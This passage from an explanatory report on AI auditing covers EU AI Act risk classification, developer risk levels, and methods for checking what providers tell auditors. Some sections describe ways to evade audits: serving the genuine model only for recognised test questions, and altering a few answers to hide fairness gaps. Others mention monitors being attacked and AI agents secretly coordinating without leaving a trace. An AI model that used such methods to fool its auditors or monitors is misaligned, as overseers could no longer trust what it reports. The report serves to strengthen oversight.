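| Migration | Recognising or identifying people at a border | Verifying travel documents |
| Democratic processes | Influencing how people vote | Organising a campaign's logistics |

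In some of these rows, one product could have both uses. A bank might buy software to detect fraud and later use its scores to refuse loans. An auditor who read only the provider's description would not learn about the second use.

### The exception that providers claim for themselves

A system on the list can still escape the category. Under Article 6(3), it is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exception applies if the provider intends the system to do any of the following:

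- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that belongs to one of the listed uses.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work.

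Software that puts job applications into a standard layout looks like it performs a narrow procedural task. If it also predicts which applicants will do well, it profiles them and is high-risk. A version that only highlights "relevant experience" is harder to classify. The provider may call this preparation, since a recruiter still reads the applications and decides. But if the logs show that recruiters rarely open an application without highlights, the software is influencing who gets the job, and choosing what to highlight may itself amount to profiling. The provider can classify the software from its design, but checking that classification requires looking at how customers use it.

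A provider can claim the exception without prior approval, but it must write down its assessment before it sells the system, give the assessment to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database.

### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for systems that providers had exempted. The final text keeps registration but requires less information.

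| Subject | Before | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of high-risk duties for AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Provider's written assessment of an exempted system | Required | Still required, from the new dates |
| Public entry for an exempted system | Condition claimed, summary of the grounds, countries where it is sold | Condition claimed, but neither the grounds nor the countries |

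An outsider reading the database will therefore learn that a provider claims its software performs "a narrow procedural task", but not why the provider thinks so. Lawmakers left out the summary of the provider's reasons to reduce costs for systems that pose little risk. That makes sense for systems that belong outside the high-risk category, but the summary would have helped outsiders find the ones that don't. For systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the entry is in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, and it doesn't include even the condition the provider claims to meet.

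The delay also affects which systems must meet the high-risk requirements. If a provider has lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. An auditor in 2028 might therefore examine two high-risk hiring tools that do the same job and find that only the newer one has to meet the requirements.

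Providers have also had to classify their systems without settled guidance. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. It will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

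### Who can overrule the provider?

National market surveillance authorities can challenge a provider's risk classification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the procedure in Article 80. An authority with "sufficient reason" to think that an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate the classification. If it finds the provider was wrong, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements within a set period. The provider faces fines if it doesn't comply, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. Article 80 provides no fine for an honest mistake that the provider corrects in time.

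The weak point is that an authority may struggle to find sufficient reason to question a classification. It may use the database to choose systems to check, but the public entry now contains less information that might raise suspicion. It can request a provider's written assessment, but it needs some way to decide which providers to ask. Complaints may help, but rejected applicants often know too little to make one, as in New York.

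Classifying a system as high-risk does not necessarily bring in an outside auditor. For seven of the eight listed areas, the provider checks its own compliance. Biometrics is the only area where it may need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess such systems. Even there, the provider can usually assess itself if it has fully applied the official standards. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other areas. For now, an employer that wants an independent check of a high-risk hiring tool generally has to pay for it itself.

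The amendments strengthen one way for an outsider to question a category. The European Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can now order the company to give access and explanations, and appoint independent auditors to help. These auditors are in a much stronger position to question a category than auditors working for the provider that chose it, because the AI Office can change the category.

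### A threshold measured in computing power

The Act classifies general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from the systems built with them. Under Article 51, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of a model classified as posing systemic risk must test it adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The July 2026 amendments appear to leave this rule and the procedure for applying it unchanged.

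A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the number of the model's parameters (its weights) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it is trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

operations, which is just below the threshold. But the Act's preamble also counts work such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. If these took another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. Whoever decides what to include can therefore decide the category without misreporting any single figure.

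An auditor could compare the provider's total with the number of operations its hardware could perform. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. This check requires records of which chips were used for which model, and only the provider has those.

The provider also starts the procedure under Article 52, by notifying the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model itself, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and a provider may ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

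These powers allow for errors in both directions, but underestimates of a model's capability are harder to correct than overestimates. A provider whose large model turns out to be weak has the evidence and a motive to present it. If a small model turns out to be unusually capable, perhaps because it learned from a larger model's outputs, the provider may say nothing, and the Commission then has to find out from someone else.

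### Levels that developers assign to their own models

Some developers set their own risk categories, based on what a model could do. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. A model is High in a field if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. In biology and chemistry, High roughly means that the model could help a novice make a known weapon, while Critical includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

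Anthropic draws a similar line in its own policy, between two levels of chemical and biological weapons risk. CB-1 covers substantial help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, while CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached either level.

| Category | Who assigns it | Main evidence | Who can overrule it |
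|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from high-risk duties under the AI Act | Provider | Intended purpose | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| Systemic risk under the AI Act | Provider notifies; Commission can designate | Training operations; capabilities | Commission |
| OpenAI's High and Critical | OpenAI | Its own tests, sometimes with outside ones | Nobody outside, under the policy itself |
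| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Anthropic | Its own tests, sometimes with outside ones | Nobody outside, under the policy itself |

A developer may assign a risk level without establishing that the model meets the definition. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. SecureBio also tested the model and gave OpenAI outside results to consider, but the decision remained OpenAI's. In May 2025, Anthropic had also applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before establishing whether the model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

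An auditor that treats a precautionary "High" label as a finding that a model has a dangerous ability will overstate what the developer knows. Suppose a developer applies the label whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model has the ability. If it labels ten models, each with a 15% chance, it should expect only one or two of them to have it. The label is a sound reason to demand safeguards for all ten, but it is weak evidence that any particular model has the ability.

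It is usually more important to check a developer's claim that a model falls below a risk level than a claim that it has reached one, because a developer whose model falls below the level avoids both the safeguards and the closer examination. Outsiders have sometimes given an opinion on such claims. METR, for example, inferred that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the Critical level for self-improvement, though it relied partly on OpenAI's scores. A claim that a model has reached a level is more credible because it is an admission, though the developer also advertises the model as powerful by giving it a dangerous-sounding level.

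### How a sound rule can misplace a system

The people who write risk categories have usually never seen the systems that will go into them. Lawmakers ask which uses of AI tend to harm people, and weapons specialists ask what kinds of help would remove an attacker's main obstacles. Even if they answer correctly, the category may be wrong for a particular system. Suppose that 97% of hiring tools that perform only a narrow procedural task are harmless. Exempting them all is a reasonable policy, but 30 of every 1,000 would be harmful, perhaps including one that drops foreign qualifications when it reformats an application. The lawmakers could not have known which 30, but an auditor testing one of them might discover that it is harmful.

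Whether an auditor can challenge a wrong classification depends on the provider's mistake. The provider may have got the facts wrong, for instance by describing software that ranks applicants as software that only reformats their applications. An auditor with access to the system can show this with little legal knowledge. Or the provider may have described the software accurately but misread the law, by treating ranking as mere preparation. The auditor can disagree, but it would be giving a legal opinion, which it may not be qualified to do, on a text that the courts have not yet interpreted.

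In the remaining case, the provider described the system and applied the rule correctly, but the system is still dangerous. An auditor cannot fix this by reclassifying the system, because the classification is right. The Commission can change the list of uses and the conditions for exemption, but it has to consider every system that the change would affect. For the system at hand, evidence of the danger itself is more useful, because Article 79 lets national authorities investigate an AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, whatever its category.

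### Would two people choose the same category?

Risk categories would be a more reliable basis for audits if different people consistently put the same system in the same category. In 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, but it could not clearly classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems among the 106 could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

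That exercise is now mainly of historical interest, because the final Act has different wording and the Commission has since drafted guidelines with worked examples, which may settle some of the doubtful cases. appliedAI also recorded only where its own assessors were unsure. It did not measure whether different assessors agreed, and two teams can each be sure of opposite answers.

To measure agreement, two teams would have to classify the same systems without seeing each other's answers. Even then, the overall agreement rate could be misleading. Suppose each team calls 20 of 100 systems high-risk, but only 10 of these are the same. The teams agree on 80 systems, but each has exempted half of the systems that the other considers high-risk. Two teams that picked their 20 at random would agree on about 68. Corrected for chance, the actual teams' agreement is only 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement.

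Both teams could agree perfectly and still choose the wrong categories, because they might be working from the same wrong description. A better test would give one team each system's description and the other team the working system and its logs, then count how often the second team chose a stricter category.

### Should the auditor accept the category?

The main argument for accepting the category is legal certainty. A provider has to know its duties before it builds and sells a system, and it can't plan if every auditor may choose a new category. Auditors would also disagree with one another, so providers could choose a lenient one. A fixed category lets the auditor set a price and a timetable, and lets readers compare audits of similar systems. An auditor paid by the day might reopen a category to win more work. The law also gives public authorities the power to reclassify systems. They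 are accountable for how they use it, and providers can challenge their decisions.

On the other hand, the category may be the most important part of the audit that nobody outside the company has checked. If it is wrong, the auditor may do every agreed test properly and still miss the danger, because the contract left out the tests that would have revealed it. The auditor may also be the only outsider who sees how the system works. In the imaginary audit of a chatbot's chemical knowledge, the developer had placed the chatbot below its danger threshold, so the auditor got three weeks. If the chatbot solves problems in the second week that a model below the threshold should not be able to solve, it makes little sense for the auditor to finish the agreed questions without challenging the classification.

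The argument from certainty is convincing about who should decide, but it is a much weaker reason for the auditor to keep quiet. An auditor's evidence that a system is misclassified does not change the provider's legal duties unless the provider or an authority acts on it. An authority needs sufficient reason to open an evaluation, and an auditor's test results are among the best reasons it could have. Under a developer's private policy there is no such authority, so the auditor's objection may be the only outside challenge the developer receives.

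A contract can address both arguments by fixing the category at the start and naming the facts on which it depends. For the hiring tool, the contract might state that the software doesn't rank applicants and that recruiters read every application. The auditor tests those facts early and may reopen the category only if one of them proves false. This keeps the cost predictable and prevents the auditor from replacing the provider's reading of the law with its own preference. It works less well for capability levels, because establishing a fact such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon may take longer than the rest of the audit. It also fails if a confidentiality clause lets the auditor report a false fact only to the provider, which may have chosen the category because it was convenient.

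## How can an auditor test part of what it has been told?

A contract can name the facts a system's risk category depends on, but the auditor still has to check whether they are true. It rarely has time to check every statement, so it needs tests that reveal a lot for the effort. The easiest take an expert a few days, while others require special hardware or a developer willing to let the auditor into its offices.

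### Rechecking a random sample

Re-performance is the auditor's own repetition of a test or classification that someone else carried out. Suppose a developer has graded 10,000 chatbot replies, and the auditor draws n of them at random and grades them again. If a share e of the developer's grades is wrong, the chance that the sample contains no wrong grade is about (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of e at which this chance drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly

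e = 3/n

An auditor that rechecks 60 replies and finds no mistake can therefore put the error rate below about 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 replies without a mistake, and 0.1% takes 3,000. One mistake among the 60 would raise the limit to about 8%.

The formula fails if the developer chooses the sample. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 grades are wrong. The chance that 60 random replies include none of them is about one in two billion, but a developer can easily pick 60 from the 7,000 correct ones. Because a developer could do this at almost any error rate, a clean sample puts no useful limit on how many grades are wrong. Staff can also produce a misleadingly clean sample without dishonesty, by handing over transcripts they have already tidied up for publication.

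The auditor should get a complete numbered list of the items before drawing the numbers. If it announces the numbers first, the developer can arrange the list around them.

A random sample will usually miss a rare mistake. A single wrong grade among 10,000 has a 0.6% chance of turning up in a sample of 60. If one dangerous reply would change the conclusion, the auditor should sample more heavily where such replies are likely, for instance among replies that mention chemistry. Sampling also can't find a test run that the developer left off the list, although a gap in the run numbers may be a clue. An auditor that repeats a faulty method will get the same faulty result. For example, rerunning SWE-bench Verified would have confirmed the published scores without revealing that some of its tests rejected working code.

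### Planted items and separate questioning

When a grader has thousands of replies to label, the auditor can mix in some whose correct label it already knows. If the auditor plants 30 harmful replies, a grader that misses 10% of such replies has a 96% chance of missing at least one. This test exposes a grader that is careless or gets worse over time, but it doesn't detect mistakes on kinds of reply that the auditor did not plant. If the planted replies are clearer than the real ones, the grader will also seem more accurate than it is, so it is best to take a few replies from the batch itself and have experts label them separately.

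Planted items can also expose a company that changes its system's answers during an audit. The auditor first learns some of the system's normal answers, for instance through an ordinary customer account, and then includes the same cases in the official audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a formula for the chance of catching the company. If it changes m of n answers, the auditor has planted k cases, and each planted case escapes recognition with probability q, the chance is

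1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

The formula shows how hard small changes are to catch. Suppose an audit compares how often two groups of 200 cases receive a favourable answer. If the gap exceeds the permitted level by one percentage point, the company can pass by changing two of the 400 answers. With five planted cases and q at 0.8, the auditor has a 2% chance of catching the changes. With 50 planted cases, the chance rises to only 18%.

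An auditor can test statements about procedures by questioning people separately, before they have seen the company's official answers. METR tried this with one Anthropic employee. Specific questions work best. For example, if a developer says its staff read every transcript a monitor flags, the auditor can ask two of the readers how many they read last week and compare their replies with the monitor's count. This can expose a procedure that staff don't follow, or an official answer that somebody wrote without asking the people who do the work. The method misses mistakes that everyone at the company shares and facts known only to the person who wrote the official answer.

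### Is this the model that customers get?

In the imaginary chemistry audit, the auditor had only the developer's word that the model being tested was the one customers would receive. Companies that sell access to a model could save money by secretly using a cheaper one for some requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three unofficial resellers that claimed to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Their services often behaved differently from the official ones, and some showed patterns consistent with false claims about which model they used. These findings give no reason to think that developers do the same.

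*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of detecting whether one model had been switched for another. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family and maker, and a hidden instruction could often make it give a false name. Classifiers that can usually distinguish models by their style did no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed copy of the original. The two also had nearly the same benchmark scores. A statistical comparison of two sets of replies could detect some compressed models, but failed when only one reply in five came from the compressed copy.

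The comparison is difficult because honest companies also run the same model in different ways. They may set a different temperature (which controls how random the replies are), discourage repetition or add hidden instructions. Cai and colleagues never got exactly matching replies to 100 prompts from commercial services and their own copy of the same model, even with the randomness turned off.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for such differences. The auditor runs its own copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it:

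score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest settings tend to shift all the replies' scores together, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature in its calculation until the scores average about zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. If there are more of these than honest settings would normally produce, another model probably wrote some of them.

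The researchers tried this on 26 services that they had classified as honest, and none had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. They then built mixtures in which another model wrote a tenth of the replies. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test detected at least 69% of the mixtures in 13 of 16 settings. In the worst case, an earlier version of one model served by its own developer under ordinary user settings, the test never detected a 10% mixture, even with 400 requests.

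Earlier tests did worse in this comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reported success with a method that needs only one reply per prompt. But when TokenRhythm's researchers set that method's threshold to tolerate honest differences, it detected none of the 10% mixtures in the main comparison. They adapted the method themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

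API-TAIL requires the weights of the claimed model, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for their leading models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) studies what auditors can infer when a commercial service shows only summaries of a model's reasoning. For a closed model, an easier check is to send the same prompts to the version supplied for the audit and to an ordinary customer account. If the responses differ greatly, the auditor can ask the company about those differences, though a filter or a hidden instruction may explain them. A close match shows only that the company has not substituted a very different model.

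### Companies that answer auditors differently

A company may also run the genuine model for the auditor and a different one for everyone else. Cai and colleagues describe how a company could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Godinot and colleagues cite a similar real case, which Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, which made the problem look smaller to the regulators.

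In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor that has its own cases with known correct answers. The auditor becomes suspicious if the company's replies contain more mistakes than an honest system should make. They prove that this test fails if the company knows the auditor's comparison data, because it can then choose replies that look both fair and plausible. An auditor should therefore keep that data private rather than depend on a public dataset.

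Privacy helped in the simulations but didn't solve the problem. Simulated companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. When the task was to recognise whether someone in a photo was smiling, the difference they could hide shrank to zero as the auditor used more cases, up to 5,000. On harder tasks, such as predicting from census data whether someone had a job, they could still hide some of the difference. Even an honest company's system makes more mistakes on hard tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more mistakes, and a dishonest company can disguise its changes as ordinary mistakes.

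A company may also change its system after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes that a company cannot take back an answer, but may later switch to any model that would have given the same answers. The auditor must therefore ask enough questions to ensure that all models consistent with those answers are about equally fair. This is difficult because a flexible model can give the same answers as another in every audited case but different answers in other cases.

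Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the company which cases the auditor checks. The company and the auditor agree on a set of, say, 2,000 cases. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from the answers that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. The auditor then fetches 400 of the answers by private information retrieval, an encryption method that prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor took. Fetching an item took under four seconds even from a database of 8 gibibytes, so the method is practical.

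With two equal groups and an excess gap of one percentage point, the paper's formula implies that changing 220 of the 2,000 answers would let the company pass at least 95% of the time. Five planted cases would then expose it about 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit. But the formula doesn't show that the company needs to change that many answers. If it accepted roughly even odds of passing, it could change only about ten, and the auditor would again catch it about 2% of the time. Hiding the audited cases therefore mainly prevents the company from being sure of the result. In any case, a sample of 400 is too small to measure a gap of one percentage point reliably.

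### Commitments, attestation and proofs

Sending a digest before the auditor chooses its sample is a cryptographic commitment. It takes almost no effort, and an auditor could use it more widely. A developer could send a digest of its test plan before testing, or of all its logs at the end of each day. If it later supplied a different version, the digests would not match. This exposes changes made after the commitment, but it does not prevent a developer from committing to a false log.

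Attestation is technical proof that a stated program produced a record on stated hardware and that nobody has altered the record. The program runs in a protected part of a chip, which calculates a digest of the software and the model's weights and signs it with a key that the chip's maker can vouch for. If the digest matches the digest of the model the auditor tested, the auditor knows that the same model produced the attested replies. The developer could still serve other customers from machines without attestation, so the auditor must also know which machines handle those customers' requests.

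Cai and colleagues tested attestation on a small model with 8 billion parameters, running on one Nvidia H100 chip. Attestation reduced the chip's output by about 15% when it handled one request at a time, and by about 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use. The test did not cover large models spread over many chips. Developers would also have to publish or share reliable digests of their models and much of the surrounding software, and auditors would have to trust the chip's maker.

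In a proof of inference, the company uses cryptography to prove that a particular model produced a particular reply, without relying on the chip or revealing the weights. Such a proof would expose a switched model even if the company controlled all its hardware. Cai and colleagues say the proofs require substantial extra computation for large models, and Ghanem and Al-Bander consider the technique not ready for routine use with the most capable ones. These limits are part of why the highest AI Assurance Level cannot yet be achieved.

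### How hard would it be to falsify a record?

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have falsified it without detection. They had in mind AI agents that do tasks such as checking invoices, but the grades suit other systems too.

| Grade | Kind of record | What the auditor could detect | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI agent's own account | Nothing | Any falsification |
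| 1 | Logs controlled by the provider | Changes by the agent | Changes by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records, with digests that an outsider has witnessed | Any later change | Records that the provider invented before signing them |
| 3 | Records from attested hardware | Invented records | An attack on the hardware or its signing key |

An audit's grade is the lowest grade among the records its conclusion depends on. An auditor with nine attested records and one ordinary log has grade 1 evidence if its conclusion depends on the log. Most of the records in a New York bias audit would have grade 1 at best, because the employer or vendor could edit the data before sending it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but as Ghanem and Al-Bander note, it doesn't require changes to those logs to be detectable.

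Better evidence can matter more than a better auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander considered an auditor appointed by a regulator, whose software had nothing in common with the system but which received only the provider's logs. They calculated that, under their assumptions, it would find most or all faults of two kinds. It would miss all faults of two other kinds, an operator rewriting the log and two agents secretly coordinating, because neither would leave a reliable trace.

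A genuine record may also lack coverage, describing only part of what the auditor takes it to describe. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example from a company that checks web pages. It observed 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its maximum. In the other eight, the page had exceeded the limit after decompression. The company could have signed and attested a correct digest of what it had read of each page, and no test for tampering would have found anything wrong, even if the unread part contained the passage the auditor needed.

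An AI audit can go wrong in the same way if a signed log contains every test run the developer saved but not the runs it stopped early. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that each important record state whether the observation was complete, what population it came from, and what it omits and why. If this information is missing, the auditor should draw conclusions only about the part the record covers. The developer usually supplies these statements, so the auditor has to check them too, for example by comparing the number of runs in the log with the computing time the tests used.

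### Making lies expensive

An auditor can't test everything, so it also depends on developers having a reason to tell the truth. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a large company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a national authority or a notified body. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

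If a company cares only about money, a lie pays when the expected gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. Suppose a false entry in a list of 1,000 test results is worth $10 million to a developer, and the auditor rechecks 60 results at random. The chance of exposure is 6%, so the penalty would have to exceed about $167 million to deter the lie. California's maximum is far too small. The European fine of 1% of turnover would be enough for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, but it concerns information given to public bodies and may not cover a false answer to an auditor the company has hired. The loss of reputation may deter the company more than either fine.

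Penalties of this kind deter only people who know their statement is false, because only they can weigh the risk. A larger fine for lying would not have prevented Anthropic's mistaken first answer about training pressure. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. A penalty for carelessness could have some effect by giving a company a reason to investigate before it answers. But a company that risks punishment whenever it corrects itself may prefer not to recheck its answers. To find honest mistakes, an auditor needs to recheck the work or see the original records.

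### Employees who speak up

Lying to an auditor is risky for a company if several people know about the lie and any of them can safely report it. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks when they report certain dangers or violations of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. People protected by these laws can expose a false statement that an auditor would not detect by sampling, such as a denial that a dangerous model exists. The protections are of little use if nobody at the company has noticed that a statement is wrong.

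California's protections cover reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but do not expressly cover reports to outside auditors. An employee who answers an auditor's questions frankly may therefore be less protected than one who writes to the state's attorney general. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Such fear would make separate interviews less informative.

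### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators a place in their offices and access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise the same day. Later that month, leaders of six companies signed a voluntary document at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

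Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working at the company, with laptops, desks and access to internal tools. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, though it can require cuts in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR is the only evaluator at the highest of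 three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes many of the terms and argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise, because all four projects are short or narrow and none examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

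| Assessor | Work | A limit on it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assesses risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, protected legal exchanges or, as a rule, details of model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developer | May publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
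| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one run, though METR had proposed a broader survey |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks on the quality and coverage of alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies the internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

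An auditor with close access can find honest mistakes as well as lies. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Before the test, OpenAI might have sincerely called the system reliable, and neither a fine nor a whistleblower would have corrected that belief, because its own staff would have shared it.

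The company can still limit an embedded evaluator's checks by withholding information. For example, checking an answer to METR's earlier question about computation between visible pieces of text requires knowing the model's architecture, which Anthropic normally keeps from METR's embedded team for fear of leaks to competitors. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR would therefore need Anthropic's permission to check this kind of claim.

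## How should an audit report treat and disclose the work of others?

Even an evaluator inside the company takes some inputs on trust, and readers of its report need to know which ones. Financial auditing has written rules for evidence that comes from other people, and many proposals for AI audits borrow from them. A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts contain material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to influence the people who use the accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt with small changes.

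### Information that the company supplies

XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), New Zealand's edition of ISA 500, requires auditors to consider whether the information they use is relevant and reliable. If the company produced the information, auditors must also decide whether it is reliable and detailed enough for their purpose and, where necessary, get evidence that it is accurate and complete. For example, an auditor who wants to test a sample of invoices may first have to establish that the list of invoices leaves none out.

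Under ISA 500, a company's answers to an auditor's questions may reveal a misstatement, but answers alone do not ordinarily show that there is none. The standard also ranks evidence roughly by reliability. Independent outside sources are usually more reliable than the company, what auditors observe themselves is more reliable than what they hear about, and a written record from the time is more reliable than a later recollection. These rules have exceptions. For example, ISA 500 notes that an independent source may be unreliable if they don't know enough about the subject.

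The right evidence also depends on whether the auditor suspects that records include something false or leave something out. An auditor can examine a company's recorded debts to find out whether it owes them. That won't reveal debts the company left out, so the auditor looks for those in later payments and unpaid invoices. A developer's list of test runs likewise won't reveal runs the developer left out.

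ISA 500 treats an outside organisation differently depending on whom it worked for. If the organisation publishes property prices for anyone to use, the auditor considers its authority, methods and record. If the company being audited hired the organisation to value its buildings, the auditor must evaluate the organisation's competence and objectivity, understand its work, and judge whether the valuation is suitable evidence. A public benchmark resembles the published prices, and a test set that a developer commissioned resembles the valuation. FrontierMath is harder to classify because OpenAI funded it but outsiders use it too. ISA 500 suggests considering how far the company could influence the source.

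These rules are changing. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed stronger requirements for judging the reliability of information, and a new definition of audit evidence that takes account of digital records. It decided against rules for particular technologies because such rules would quickly become outdated. The public can comment until 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standards.

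### Written statements, experts and other auditors

A financial auditor also asks managers to confirm certain matters in writing, much as METR does with its assurance checklist. ISA 580 covers these written representations. According to XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580*, they are necessary evidence but are not sufficient on their own for any matter they cover. The Australian edition, *Compiled Auditing Standard* (2011), adds that even reliable statements from managers do not affect the nature or extent of the other evidence the auditor needs.

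If managers will not sign a statement that they have met their responsibility for the accounts and given the auditor all relevant information, ISA 580 requires the auditor to give no opinion.

ISA 620 applies when the auditor hires its own expert, such as an actuary. The auditor must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, agree on the scope of the work, and judge whether the findings are reasonable. It must also examine any important assumptions, methods and source data. According to The Accountant's *IAASB makes targeted revisions*, the IAASB has amended ISA 620 and several related standards to match new ethical requirements for relying on outside experts.

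ISA 600 covers audits of groups of companies, in which other firms may audit some of the subsidiaries. The group's auditor has to direct and review those firms' work and takes responsibility for the opinion on the whole group.

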